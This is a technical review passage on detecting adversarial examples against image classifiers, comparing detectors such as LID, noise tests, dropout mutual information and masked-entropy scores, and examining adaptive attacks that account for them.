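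All these figures come from attacks that did not take MagNet into account. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed MagNet with more than 99% success by building adversarial examples against their own copy of the defence.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality: easier at low κ, if the defender knows κ

In 2018 Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how an input's nearest neighbours are spaced. For an input x with k neighbours at distances r_1 to r_k, in increasing order, the estimate is

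LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ_i ln(r_i / r_k) ]^−1

If points fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the number within a radius r grows as r^d, and the estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is close to d. The estimate is high when most of the k nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one. The method computes LID from the network's activations at each layer and trains a detector on the values for clean and adversarial images.

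Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested this detector with κ from 0 to 40. They first trained a separate detector for each κ, which assumes the defender knows the attacker's κ. Then they trained one detector on examples from all five values of κ. The table gives the detection rates for Carlini–Wagner attacks.

| κ | CIFAR-10, trained on the same κ | CIFAR-10, trained on all κ | MNIST, trained on the same κ | MNIST, trained on all κ |
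|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 43.1% | 53.8% | 44.8% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 42.7% | 36.8% | 31.1% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 43.7% | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 41.7% | 48.9% | 39.2% |

When the defender knows κ, detection on CIFAR-10 falls steeply up to κ = 20 and then levels off. On MNIST it falls up to κ = 30 and partly recovers at 40. The AUROC shows a similar pattern, falling from 0.991 to 0.829 on CIFAR-10, so the choice of threshold doesn't fully explain the decline.

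When the defender trains on all five settings, the advantage at κ = 0 on CIFAR-10 almost disappears. Examples near the boundary seem to have a distinctive pattern of LID values that a detector can learn when trained on them alone, but not when it must also recognise the other examples. The high detection rate at κ = 0 therefore depends on the defender knowing the attacker's setting.

Detection also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, the LID detector caught 89.2% of Carlini–Wagner examples but only 42.9% of examples from one version of the elastic-net attack. For that version, detection rose to 60.4% at κ = 10, then fell at higher κ. Both attacks are designed to produce near-ties at κ = 0, so a near-tie alone doesn't make an example easy for LID to detect.

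The general decline may occur because an example near the boundary has activations between those of two classes, where the neighbours are unusually spaced. As κ increases, its activations in the later layers become more like those of the wrong class. The recovery on MNIST could occur because larger perturbations produce unusual activations in the earlier layers. Lu and colleagues did not test either explanation, but measuring LID separately in each layer as κ increases would test both directly.

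### Low-κ examples that fail to transfer

Lu and colleagues also made the examples on a different network and tested them on the one with the LID detector. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate for Carlini–Wagner examples rose with κ, from 1.0% at κ = 0 to 17.7% at κ = 40. Most of these examples had not fooled the second network, which complicates the apparent reversal of the earlier result, because failed attacks are hard to detect and don't need to be detected. Without the detector, the second network classified 96.3% of the examples correctly at κ = 0 and 84.5% at κ = 40.

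A more useful measure is the share of examples that both escaped the detector and fooled the network. On MNIST, the reported rates imply that this share rose from 0.6% at κ = 0 to 28.5% at κ = 20 and 61.4% at κ = 40, while the detection rate stayed between 26% and 39%. On CIFAR-10, the share rose only from 3.7% to 9.6%. An attacker who has to craft examples on a network other than the target therefore has reason to use a large κ, even if the detector catches slightly more of them.

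### Noise and distance from the boundary

If an adversarial example is only just inside the wrong class, slight random changes to its pixels can make the attack fail. But a clean image may also be close to a decision boundary, so closeness alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, base a detector on two properties of clean images: random noise rarely changes their predicted class, but a gradient-based attack can change it in a few steps. Both can hold because random noise in a high-dimensional space moves an image very little in any particular direction.

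An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has a total length of about 39, but it moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from a given flat boundary. The noise pushes a clean image that is 0.3 from the boundary across it about 0.1% of the time, although a change of length 0.3 aimed directly at the boundary would reach it. An adversarial example that is only 0.05 past the boundary is pushed back across about 31% of the time.

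The detector's noise test measures how much the output probabilities change when it adds Gaussian noise to an image, and flags the image if the change is large. Its boundary tests count the gradient steps needed to move the prediction to a chosen class, or to any other class, and flag images that need too many. The detector accepts an image only if it passes all the tests.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-101. When the attack ignored the detector, the noise test separated adversarial images from clean ones perfectly, but the number of steps needed to reach a chosen class did not distinguish them. When the attack also penalised sensitivity to noise, the adversarial images became as stable as clean ones after about 100 steps, and from about that point they needed more steps to reach another class. The attack had moved them deeper into the wrong class's region,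 where the number of steps can reveal them even though the noise test cannot.

Yu and colleagues aimed their attack at the clean image's output probabilities, with those of the correct class and the target class swapped. The swap leaves the entropy unchanged, so an example that matched these probabilities exactly would look normal to any entropy detector. They avoided aiming for a probability of 1 because such a saturated output makes the change under noise larger and easier to detect.

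High confidence therefore has two opposite effects on a noise test. It gives the probability further to fall if noise does move the logits, but it also makes the predicted class harder to change. Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that bounds the second effect. If any change to an image flips its predicted class, then

margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

where Δ is the vector of changes in the logits. To flip the class, the leading logit's fall and some rival's rise must together cover the margin, and two changes with a given combined length have the largest sum when they are equal. An example with a margin of 10 can therefore keep its wrong label under any noise that moves the logits by less than 7.1. This is consistent with the failure of Kalita and Singh's noise-only score against PGD at large budgets.

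### The trade-off between the two tests

Yu and colleagues varied the attack's loss, learning rate and perturbation budget rather than κ. These also affect how far the image moves past the decision boundary. Their main test used an attack designed to pass every part of the detector, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, which is about three times the common 8/255 and often visibly distorts the image. The table gives the detection rates on ImageNet at a false positive rate of 20%.

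| Loss and learning rate | Noise test | Steps to a chosen class | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| Cross-entropy, 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Cross-entropy, 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner margin, 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 68.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner margin, 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 71.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner margin, 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 80.9% |

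As the learning rate rises, the noise test fails and the boundary test improves. At a 20% false positive rate, the full detector catches 49.0% of attacks in its worst case, which is better than the 20% that guessing would catch but far from reliable.

The trade-off is weaker on CIFAR-10, where the worst detection rate was 37.4% at the same false positive rate. The CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues also expect clean CIFAR-10 images to be further from the decision boundary because the images have fewer dimensions. Both differences make clean images behave more like adversarial ones. Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector when its two assumptions fail.

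When attackers ignore the detector, the results are closer to those of the κ studies. At a false positive rate of 5% and an L∞ budget of 0.03, the full detector caught 97.6% of ImageNet attacks that used the cross-entropy loss and 98.1% of those that used the margin loss. At a budget of 0.1, it caught 89.6% of the cross-entropy attacks and 57.0% of the margin attacks. Yu and colleagues report that the margin loss moves images much further past the boundary. In their timing test, moving such an image to a chosen class took 3.46 seconds on average, compared with 1.06 seconds for the cross-entropy loss and 0.40 seconds for clean images.

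Larger perturbations thus made detection harder here but easier with MagNet's detector. Reconstruction error depends on the perturbation itself, which grows with κ. A noise test measures how much the classifier's output changes around the perturbed image, and that output can become more stable as the image moves away from the decision boundary. Comparing the methods directly would require running both on the same examples, at several values of κ and one false positive rate, and counting only the examples that fool the classifier.

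## Do several models or several views of the input reveal what one softmax output hides?

A digit classifier can give the same softmax output for an ambiguous digit and a picture of a shirt. Several predictions for each image might distinguish the two, if the predictions are all similarly uncertain for the digit but differ for the shirt. Researchers get these predictions from several networks, from random variations of one network, or from altered copies of the input. An adversarial example would stand out if its predictions varied more than those for clean images, even when the attacked network is confident.

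### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. Each network classifies the input separately, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) used ten networks, which takes ten times as much computation as one network, both to train and to classify each image.

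Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and works as follows:

1. Choose at random which units to silence.
2. Run the image through the remaining units and record the softmax probabilities.
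3. Repeat this T times, with a new random choice each time.
4. Average the T sets of probabilities.

Ensembles and dropout both approximate a Bayesian calculation that averages predictions over every possible setting of the weights, weighting each by its probability given the training data. The full calculation is infeasible for a deep network, so an ensemble samples a few separately trained settings, while dropout samples variations around one.

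### Mutual information

Let p_1 to p_T be the predictions and p̄ their average. The entropy of the average, H(p̄), is the predictive entropy. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions:

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_i H(p_i)

To see why this measures disagreement, suppose someone picks one of the T models at random and draws a class from its probabilities. Before we learn which model was picked, our uncertainty about the class is H(p̄). Learning that it was model i changes our uncertainty to H(p_i), which averages to the second term over the T models. The difference is the average reduction in uncertainty about the class from knowing the model.

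Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the class reveals about the model. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) therefore uses it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The higher it is, the more the true label would help to decide which models are right. It can be low even when the prediction is uncertain.

Since p̄_k is the average of the probabilities p_ik that the models give to class k, the formula can also take the form

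I = (1/T) Σ_i Σ_k p_ik ln(p_ik / p̄_k)

This is the average KL divergence of the individual predictions from their mean. It is never negative and is zero only if all the predictions are the same.

| Two predictions over two classes | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
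| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, each model puts all its probability on a different class, so all the entropy comes from disagreement between the models. When both models give 50/50 predictions, none of the entropy comes from disagreement. In the bottom row, every model puts all its probability on the same wrong class, which is the result an attacker wants.

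### Low entropy forces low mutual information

Mean entropy can't be negative, so mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. If the averaged prediction has entropy 0.05, the mutual information is at most 0.05, however many models there are. Smith and Gal point out that an attack that pushes predictive entropy close to zero therefore also pushes mutual information close to zero.

But the bound applies to each input separately, and a detector compares inputs. Suppose two dropout passes give a clean image probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65 for its top class, and give an adversarial image 0.99 and 0.90. The clean image has a predictive entropy of 0.61 and a mutual information of 0.006. The adversarial image has about a third of the entropy, 0.21, but nearly four times the mutual information, 0.022. A detector based on disagreement between passes can therefore work where an entropy detector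 rates the clean image as more suspicious, as long as the attack leaves some entropy.

### Ambiguous digits and blended digits

Smith and Gal hypothesize that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images, the thin region of image space that realistic pictures occupy. If so, a useful score should be high off the manifold and low on it, even for ambiguous realistic images.

Smith and Gal tested this on MNIST by moving gradually from one digit to another along two paths. One path blended the pixels, so the halfway image was two faint digits on top of each other. The other gradually changed the few numbers that an autoencoder compresses each digit into. The images reconstructed from those numbers still resemble handwriting, so Smith and Gal treated this path as staying close to the manifold.

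Predictive entropy rose on both paths wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information peaked on the blended path but stayed roughly constant on the other. The pattern held for the halfway images between 3,000 random pairs of digits from different classes. Mutual information clearly separated blended images from realistic ones, but entropy didn't, so an entropy detector would flag both kinds of image.

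This shows that dropout can distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity in some natural cases. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody chose the blended digits to make the network's predictions agree across dropout passes.

The same study also found unfamiliar images on which dropout shows no disagreement. Smith and Gal used an autoencoder to compress each digit to two numbers, then mapped the network's uncertainty across the whole plane. Mutual information was low near the training data, as it should be. Further out there were "holes", where the decoded images were nonsense but the network classified them confidently, including one meaningless shape it labelled a "2". They suggest that attacks exploit such regions, and attribute the holes to dropout exploring only the neighbourhood of one trained network. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes, though Smith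 and Gal judged this only by eye.

### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal then tested detection on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. They ran each image through the network 20 times with dropout on. The convolutional layers had no dropout, so all 20 passes used the same image features and differed only in which of them reached the output layer.

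Smith and Gal attacked the network with dropout on and with dropout off, using three attacks with L∞ budgets of 5 and 10, presumably in steps on the 0–255 colour scale. The fast gradient method (FGM) is another name for FGSM. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats it in small steps, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The detector had to separate the resulting images from a mixture of clean test images and test images with random Gaussian noise. The table gives the AUROC when high values count as suspicious.

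| Attack | Budget | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information | Mutual information, successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 0.733 |
| BIM | 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 0.723 |
| MIM | 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 0.669 |
| MIM | 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 0.665 |
| FGM | 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 0.497 |
| FGM | 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.491 |

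Under the iterative attacks, entropy was lower on adversarial images than on other images, and averaging over dropout passes made this effect much stronger. Only mutual information was higher on the adversarial images. Smith and Gal attribute this to the many clean photographs that the network finds ambiguous. These photographs have high entropy, but their predictions vary little between dropout passes, so they trigger a detector based on entropy but not one based on mutual information.

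The noisy images may also have contributed to the reversal. If noise makes the network less certain, it raises the entropy of images the detector shouldn't flag. Including noisy images is a reasonable test, since a detector shouldn't flag every grainy photograph, but separate results for clean and noisy images would show how much each contributes to the reversal.

An AUROC of 0.728 is also modest. In 27% of random pairs, the unattacked image causes more disagreement than the adversarial one. Treating low dropout entropy as the sign of an attack would give an AUROC of 0.929 for the same attack and at least that for all four iterative settings. Mutual information was therefore not the most informative score against these attacks, but a defender could have used it without knowing in advance that the attack raises confidence.

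None of the scores detected FGM examples much better than chance. Smith and Gal suspect this is related to FGM's low success rate, which was about 55% against the dropout network, compared with about 90% for the iterative attacks. Failed attacks can't be the whole explanation, because mutual information stayed at chance even when they counted only successful attacks.

In this experiment, BIM with a budget of 5 changed the predicted class more often with dropout on (90.0% of the time) than with it off (75.7%), even though the paper concludes that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. Smith and Gal note that dropout lowered the network's accuracy here, perhaps because they dropped a large share of the units, so its predictions may have been easier to change from the start.

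### When only one member of an ensemble is under attack

Schweighofer and colleagues found a different pattern with ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks. They attacked a single network using FGSM and L∞ PGD, both with a budget of 8/255, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. They kept only images that this network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it, so failed attacks can't explain their results.

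Under FGSM, entropy rose for the attacked network and rose more clearly for the ensemble's average. The best detectors were the predictive entropy of the ensemble and the mean entropy of its members. Mutual information and related measures of disagreement did worse.

The detectors ranked differently under PGD. The attacked network's own entropy fell, so a detector that flagged high entropy did worse than chance. The ensemble's predictive entropy rose slightly, and measures of disagreement were the best detectors.

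These results fit the fact that predictive entropy is the sum of the networks' mean entropy and mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree. FGSM seems to raise the mean entropy, so a score that subtracts it loses a useful signal. PGD lowers the entropy of at least the attacked network, which partly cancels the effect of disagreement on predictive entropy, so subtracting the mean entropy helps. Whether mutual information is the better score therefore depends on how confident the attack leaves the individual networks.

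It also matters which networks the attack targets. Suppose an attack makes one of ten networks assign probability 1 to a wrong class, while the other nine still assign probability 1 to the right one. The averaged prediction is (0.1, 0.9), with an entropy of 0.33, all of it from disagreement. If the attack fools five networks, the entropy rises to 0.69. If it fools all ten, both entropy and disagreement fall to zero. Disagreement therefore depends on how many of the networks the attack transfers to.

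An attack that fools only one of ten networks fails against a system that averages their predictions, so the ensemble would have resisted some of the attacks the detector catches anyway. The detector may still be useful if the deployed system predicts with a single network and uses the others only as a check.

| | Smith and Gal | Schweighofer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the attack | The dropout network | One network |
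| Source of the disagreement score | The same dropout network | An ensemble of ten networks |
| Predictive entropy under iterative attack | Much lower than on other images | Slightly higher than on clean images |
| Disagreement under iterative attack | Higher, AUROC 0.66–0.73 | Higher, and the best detector |
| Single-step attack | Both scores near chance | Predictive entropy better than disagreement |

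Schweighofer and colleagues expect that attacking the ensemble's average would give fairly similar results, because adversarial examples often transfer between similar networks. This is doubtful for PGD, because an attack on the average directly favours perturbations that make all the networks agree. In Smith and Gal's experiment, attacking the averaged prediction produced very low entropies. Attacks aimed at uncertainty scores can go further by including the score in their objective.

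When Schweighofer and colleagues reversed the rule for PGD, flagging low values, the attacked network's entropy was the best score. They do not recommend this approach as a defence because it relies on knowing that the attack makes the network overconfident, and because an attacker could keep the entropy close to that of the original image.

There is no sign that disagreement is generally the better measure for unfamiliar natural images either. A measure of disagreement performed best on only one of 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. For attacks on speech recognition, Däubener and colleagues' results also favoured entropy over mutual information from dropout.

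### Dropout variance

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues used a simpler measure of disagreement in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). Their detector runs the image through the network several times with dropout on, adds up the variance of each class's output across the passes, and flags the image if the sum is above a threshold. Carlini and Wagner re-examined this and other detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). According to Smith and Gal, the dropout method partly worked and all the others failed. They also caution that attackers with full access to a dropout network can still fool it with changes too small for people to notice.

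Smith and Gal explain why variance might work by deriving it from mutual information. Replacing ln p with its first-order approximation around p = 1, which is p − 1, gives

I ≈ Σ_k [ (1/T) Σ_i p_ik² − p̄_k² ]

The expression in brackets is the variance of class k's probability over the passes. Mutual information is therefore roughly the sum of these variances.

The approximation is poor when some of the probabilities are close to zero, as they are in confident predictions. In the earlier example, the passes gave the clean image 0.75 and 0.65 and the adversarial image 0.99 and 0.90. The summed variances are 0.0050 and 0.0041, so the clean image looks slightly more suspicious by variance, although the adversarial image looks far more suspicious by mutual information. A change in probability from 0.01 to 0.10 adds little to the variance but much more to the mutual information. Results for one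 score may therefore not hold for the other, particularly for confident mistakes.

Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, changed how the detector chooses which units to keep. Ordinary dropout drops every unit with the same probability. Their method randomly draws units from each layer C times, with replacement, and keeps every unit drawn at least once. A unit with probability p_i per draw is kept with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^C, so one with p_i = 0.01 is kept about 63% of the time with 100 draws. The method rescales the weights so that their average over the draws equals their trained values.

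For each image, the detector searches for the draw probabilities that minimise the output variance, and flags the image if that minimum is still above the threshold. On clean images, the minimisation should remove variance that would otherwise cause false alarms. Sheikholeslami and colleagues assume that it works less well on adversarial images because the network is unstable there. They report markedly better detection than with uniform dropout on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cats and dogs. Their argument is empirical because they can't derive the detection rate, which depends on a perturbation the defender doesn't know. The assumption would fail if an attacker found a wrong prediction that was stable.

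### Entropy over masked copies of one image

Predictions can also differ because the input does, as in Kalita and Singh's consistency score. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* alters the image by covering part of it. Its score, Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy (SMCE), takes four steps:

1. Place a small dark square in the top left corner of the image.
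2. Classify the masked image and compute the entropy of the softmax output.
3. Move the square across and down the image, repeating the calculation at each position.
4. Average the entropies, and flag the image if the average exceeds a threshold.

The paper measures entropy in bits and uses a default threshold of 0.1, which is about 0.07 nats. A 7-by-7 square that moves one pixel at a time has 676 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, and each position needs its own prediction.

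SMCE is a mean entropy with no term for disagreement, although the paper presents it as a measure of how much predictions fluctuate. If the network is certain of "cat" for half of the masking square's positions and certain of "dog" for the other half, every masked copy has zero entropy, so SMCE is zero, while mutual information over the same copies would be 0.69. If the mask never affects the prediction, SMCE is just the entropy of the original output. SMCE adds information only when covering part of the image makes the network less sure.

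The experiments used CIFAR-10 and ten attacks. The main results use a 7-by-7 mask and a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy. The published precision and recall figures imply equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so the false positive rates can be calculated.

| Attack | Adversarial images detected | Clean images flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
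| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
| APGD | 82% | 32% | 75.0% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

The score worked best against JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels, and DeepFool, whose examples already have high entropy without a mask. It worked less well against PGD, APGD and BIM, which tend to produce confident mistakes. This is close to the ranking one would expect from ordinary softmax entropy. But the score did better than chance on PGD, whereas Kalita and Singh found that ordinary confidence did much worse than chance. This suggests that masking helps, unless the PGD attack was weak, which is hard to judge because the paper gives no perturbation budgets. Reporting the entropy of the unmasked images alongside SMCE would separate the two explanations.

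The false positive rates differ so much because the paper uses the best threshold for each attack, which a defender could do only if they knew the attack in advance. With the default threshold for all attacks, accuracy was above 75% for most, above 90% for JSMA and DeepFool, and above 60% for BIM, compared with 50% for guessing.

The paper recommends a 7-by-7 mask over 3-by-3 and 9-by-9 masks, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy against PGD was 71.0% with the 3-by-3 mask, 76.0% with the 7-by-7 and 74.5% with the 9-by-9. The rounding of these figures suggests that each comes from about 200 images. If so, the standard error is around 3 points, and the difference between the 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 masks could easily be chance.

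The classifier's quality made a larger difference. With a ResNet-18 that was only 80.8% accurate, average detection accuracy over the ten attacks fell from 81% to 65%, probably again because the classifier was less confident on clean images. Classifier accuracy isn't the only factor, since average detection accuracy was 73% with a VGG-11 that was 81.3% accurate.

The paper also compares its 76% against PGD with the roughly 47% that adversarial training achieves on the same kind of network, but these figures measure different things. The 76% is the share of all images, clean and attacked, that the detector correctly labels as clean or attacked, while the 47% is the share of attacked images that a network assigns to the right one of ten classes.

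The paper reports no attack designed to account for the mask, but constructing one looks straightforward. The attacker could average the loss for a chosen wrong class over the masked copies and follow the gradient of that average, which would push every copy towards the same confident mistake. SMCE would then fall along with the loss. Mutual information over the copies would also fall, because the copies would all give the same answer.

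## What happens when the attacker knows that confidence is checked?

Most of the detection results so far come from fixed attacks, which ignore the detector. An adaptive attack accounts for the detector, for example by including its score in the quantity that the attack optimises. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* treats a defence's success against earlier attacks as necessary but not sufficient, because there are often thousands of ways to make a fixed attack fail. Flagging low confidence is one way to make DeepFool fail, because DeepFool stops where the top classes are nearly tied. An attacker who knows about the threshold can keep changing the input until its confidence is above the threshold.

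### Can an attacker reach a typical entropy?

Softmax entropy is a continuous function of the logits, and in nearly all image classifiers the logits are continuous functions of the pixels, so a gradual change to an image can't make the entropy jump. Suppose an attack can produce both a low-confidence and a very high-confidence version of the same misclassification, and a continuous path connects the two images without leaving the wrong class or the perturbation budget. Entropy then takes every intermediate value somewhere on that path. If the typical entropy of clean images is one of those values, some image on the path is misclassified with normal entropy.

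A single confident mistake is often enough to guarantee such a path. The straight line from the clean image, which the network classifies correctly, to the confident mistake stays within the budget, because L2 and L∞ budgets allow convex sets of images. At some point on this line, the wrong class becomes the most probable class for the last time. It ties with another class there, so the entropy is at least 0.69. After that point, the network predicts the wrong class to the end of the line, and the entropy passes through every value between 0.69 and that of the confident mistake.

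Suppose a two-class network classifies a clean image correctly with a margin of 6 logits, and so an entropy of 0.017. If an attack can produce an image that the network misclassifies with a margin of 10, and so an entropy of 0.0005, then some image on the straight line between the two is misclassified with a margin of exactly 6. That image has the same entropy as the clean one, so neither a one-sided nor a two-sided entropy test can distinguish them.

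The argument fails if no mistake within the attacker's budget is as confident as a typical clean prediction. It also guarantees less when clean images typically have an entropy above 0.69, as they may with many classes. The attacker then needs a mistake with even higher entropy, and the path from that mistake to the confident one may pass through another class.

Image files store colour values in whole steps, so a real path consists of small jumps, but these rarely matter. In the earlier linear example, where changing a colour value by one unit shifts the logit gap by 0.1, a single step of 1/255 shifts it by 0.0004. Processing that is random or changes abruptly would break continuity more seriously.

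An attack may fail to find a suitable mistake even when one exists. Hendrycks and Gimpel's constrained attack, for example, often missed its target range of entropies. The argument also covers only one score at a time. Entropy might look normal three-quarters of the way along the line, while stability under noise might look normal only near the start, so a detector that checks both could still flag every mistake on the line.

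The argument also doesn't apply to every score. Entropy is too high for hesitant mistakes and too low for very confident ones, so it has a normal value somewhere in between. But the distance between an image's features and the training data might already be suspiciously large at the decision boundary and keep growing as the image moves past it.

### Evaluating with the most confident mistake

*Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models*, a 2018 conference submission by Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot, proposed a way to test models that decline to classify an input if their confidence is below a threshold t. Its MaxConfidence attacks look for the permitted image on which a wrong class has the highest probability. An ordinary attack that stops at the first mistake can make such a model look much safer than it is, because the threshold rejects low-confidence mistakes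 and the attack stops before finding high-confidence ones.

Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature* that an attacker working on a single image doesn't need to know the confidence threshold t if t is at least 0.5. The attack succeeds if some wrong class has a probability above t, because no other class can then have a higher probability. The permitted image with the largest wrong-class probability therefore succeeds whenever any permitted image does.

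This reasoning fails when the threshold t is below 0.5. Suppose t is 0.4, and one permitted image gives the right class 0.50 and a wrong class 0.45. Another gives the same wrong class 0.42, the right class 0.30 and a third class 0.28. An attacker who maximises the wrong-class probability chooses the first image, which the model classifies correctly, even though the second would have been misclassified and passed the confidence check.

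The optimality claim also holds only if the attacker can find the maximum. Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot claim optimality in several theoretical settings, of which only attacks on linear models are realistic. When the logits are linear in the pixels, the log-probability of each class is a concave function of the image, so a search can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. Deep networks offer no such guarantee, so a search may miss a more confident mistake.

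They also proposed plotting two rates as t varies:

- The success rate is the share of clean images that the model accepts and classifies correctly.
- The failure rate is the share of attacked images that the model accepts and misclassifies.

A rejected image counts as neither a success nor a failure. With success rate on the vertical axis and failure rate on the horizontal axis, a better model has a curve closer to the upper left. Suppose a threshold of 0.9 accepts 880 correct predictions on 1,000 clean images and 600 mistakes on their attacked versions. That threshold gives a point at 88% success and 60% failure. If the evaluation used only near-ties as attacks, the threshold would reject them all, and the point would be at 88% and 0%.

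Unlike AUROC, the success–failure curve doesn't reward a model for flagging failed attacks, and it penalizes the model for rejecting or misclassifying clean images. Fixing the threshold t reduces the curve to a single operating point, which is also the idea behind confidence-thresholded robust error.

### Taking the worst attack for each image

Papers often report a separate error rate for each attack and treat the highest as the worst case. Goodfellow shows that this can greatly underestimate the danger. Suppose a test set has two images, and one attack fools the model only on the first while another fools it only on the second. Each attack alone produces an error rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both and choose the better result for each image raises it to 100%. With n images and n attacks that each fool the model on only one image, a different one for each attack, the highest single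 rate is 1/n but the combined rate is still 100%.

Ian Goodfellow's attack bundling combines several attacks. Against a defense with a confidence threshold t, it keeps the most confident mistake that any of the attacks finds for each image. This doesn't require knowing t, but knowing it helps an attacker with many images and limited computing time, who can concentrate on the images for which no mistake has yet exceeded t.

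On an MNIST network that showed some resistance to attack, a PGD attack with 1,000 steps was stronger than one with 40, so testing with the 40-step attack alone would have made the network look safer than it was. The test used an L∞ budget of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Combining both attacks with random noise was slightly stronger, and restarting the attacks several times strengthened the result further.

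Even a bundled attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate, since an untried attack might do better. It can also overestimate what a real attacker could do, because some attackers can't test many candidates before committing to one, and a service may ban accounts that seem to be experimenting. An attacker with a copy of the model avoids such bans by testing candidates on the copy.

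### An adaptive attack on the consistency score

Kalita and Singh tested whether an attacker could also evade their consistency score, which had detected ordinary PGD much better than confidence did. They attacked four of their fourteen CIFAR-10 networks, using three random seeds, 20 steps and L∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The attack maximised the usual classification loss minus a penalty for predictions that change under the detector's six mild image transformations. A weight λ set the strength of the penalty, so at λ = 0 the attack ignored the detector.

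| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of consistency, clean against attacked | AUROC of MSP, correct against wrong on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.43 |

With λ = 5, attacked images were more stable than clean ones, so the detector ranked the clean images as more likely to be adversarial. But nearly all of these attacks failed to fool the network. Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this one objective, an attacker can fool the network or keep the image stable, but can rarely do both.

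The AUROC of 0.09 is a poor measure of how well the detector catches successful attacks, which are the ones that matter. It compares clean images with all attacked images, so it averages the AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, weighted by their shares. At 4/255, only 6% of attacks succeed. Even if the detector separated all of these from the clean images, the overall AUROC would still be 0.09 if the AUROC for failed attacks were about 0.03.

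The results at 8/255 raise more doubt about the detector. Successful attacks have a weight of 9% in the overall AUROC of 0.05, so their own AUROC can be at most 0.05 / 0.09 ≈ 0.56, or about 0.65 allowing for rounding. They were therefore harder to detect than ordinary PGD attacks, which had an AUROC of 0.76. With the weaker penalty, λ = 1, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.78, so it isn't clear that this penalty helped successful attacks evade the detector.

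The trade-off may also come partly from how the attack is set up. The penalty rewards stability of whichever class the network currently predicts. Until the image crosses the decision boundary, that class is the correct one, so the penalty opposes the classification loss, which pushes the image towards a mistake. Because the six changes are mild, the two terms involve nearly the same loss, and with λ = 5 the penalty should usually outweigh the classification loss. The attack's steps would then make correct predictions more stable, which would explain both the low success rate and the low AUROC.

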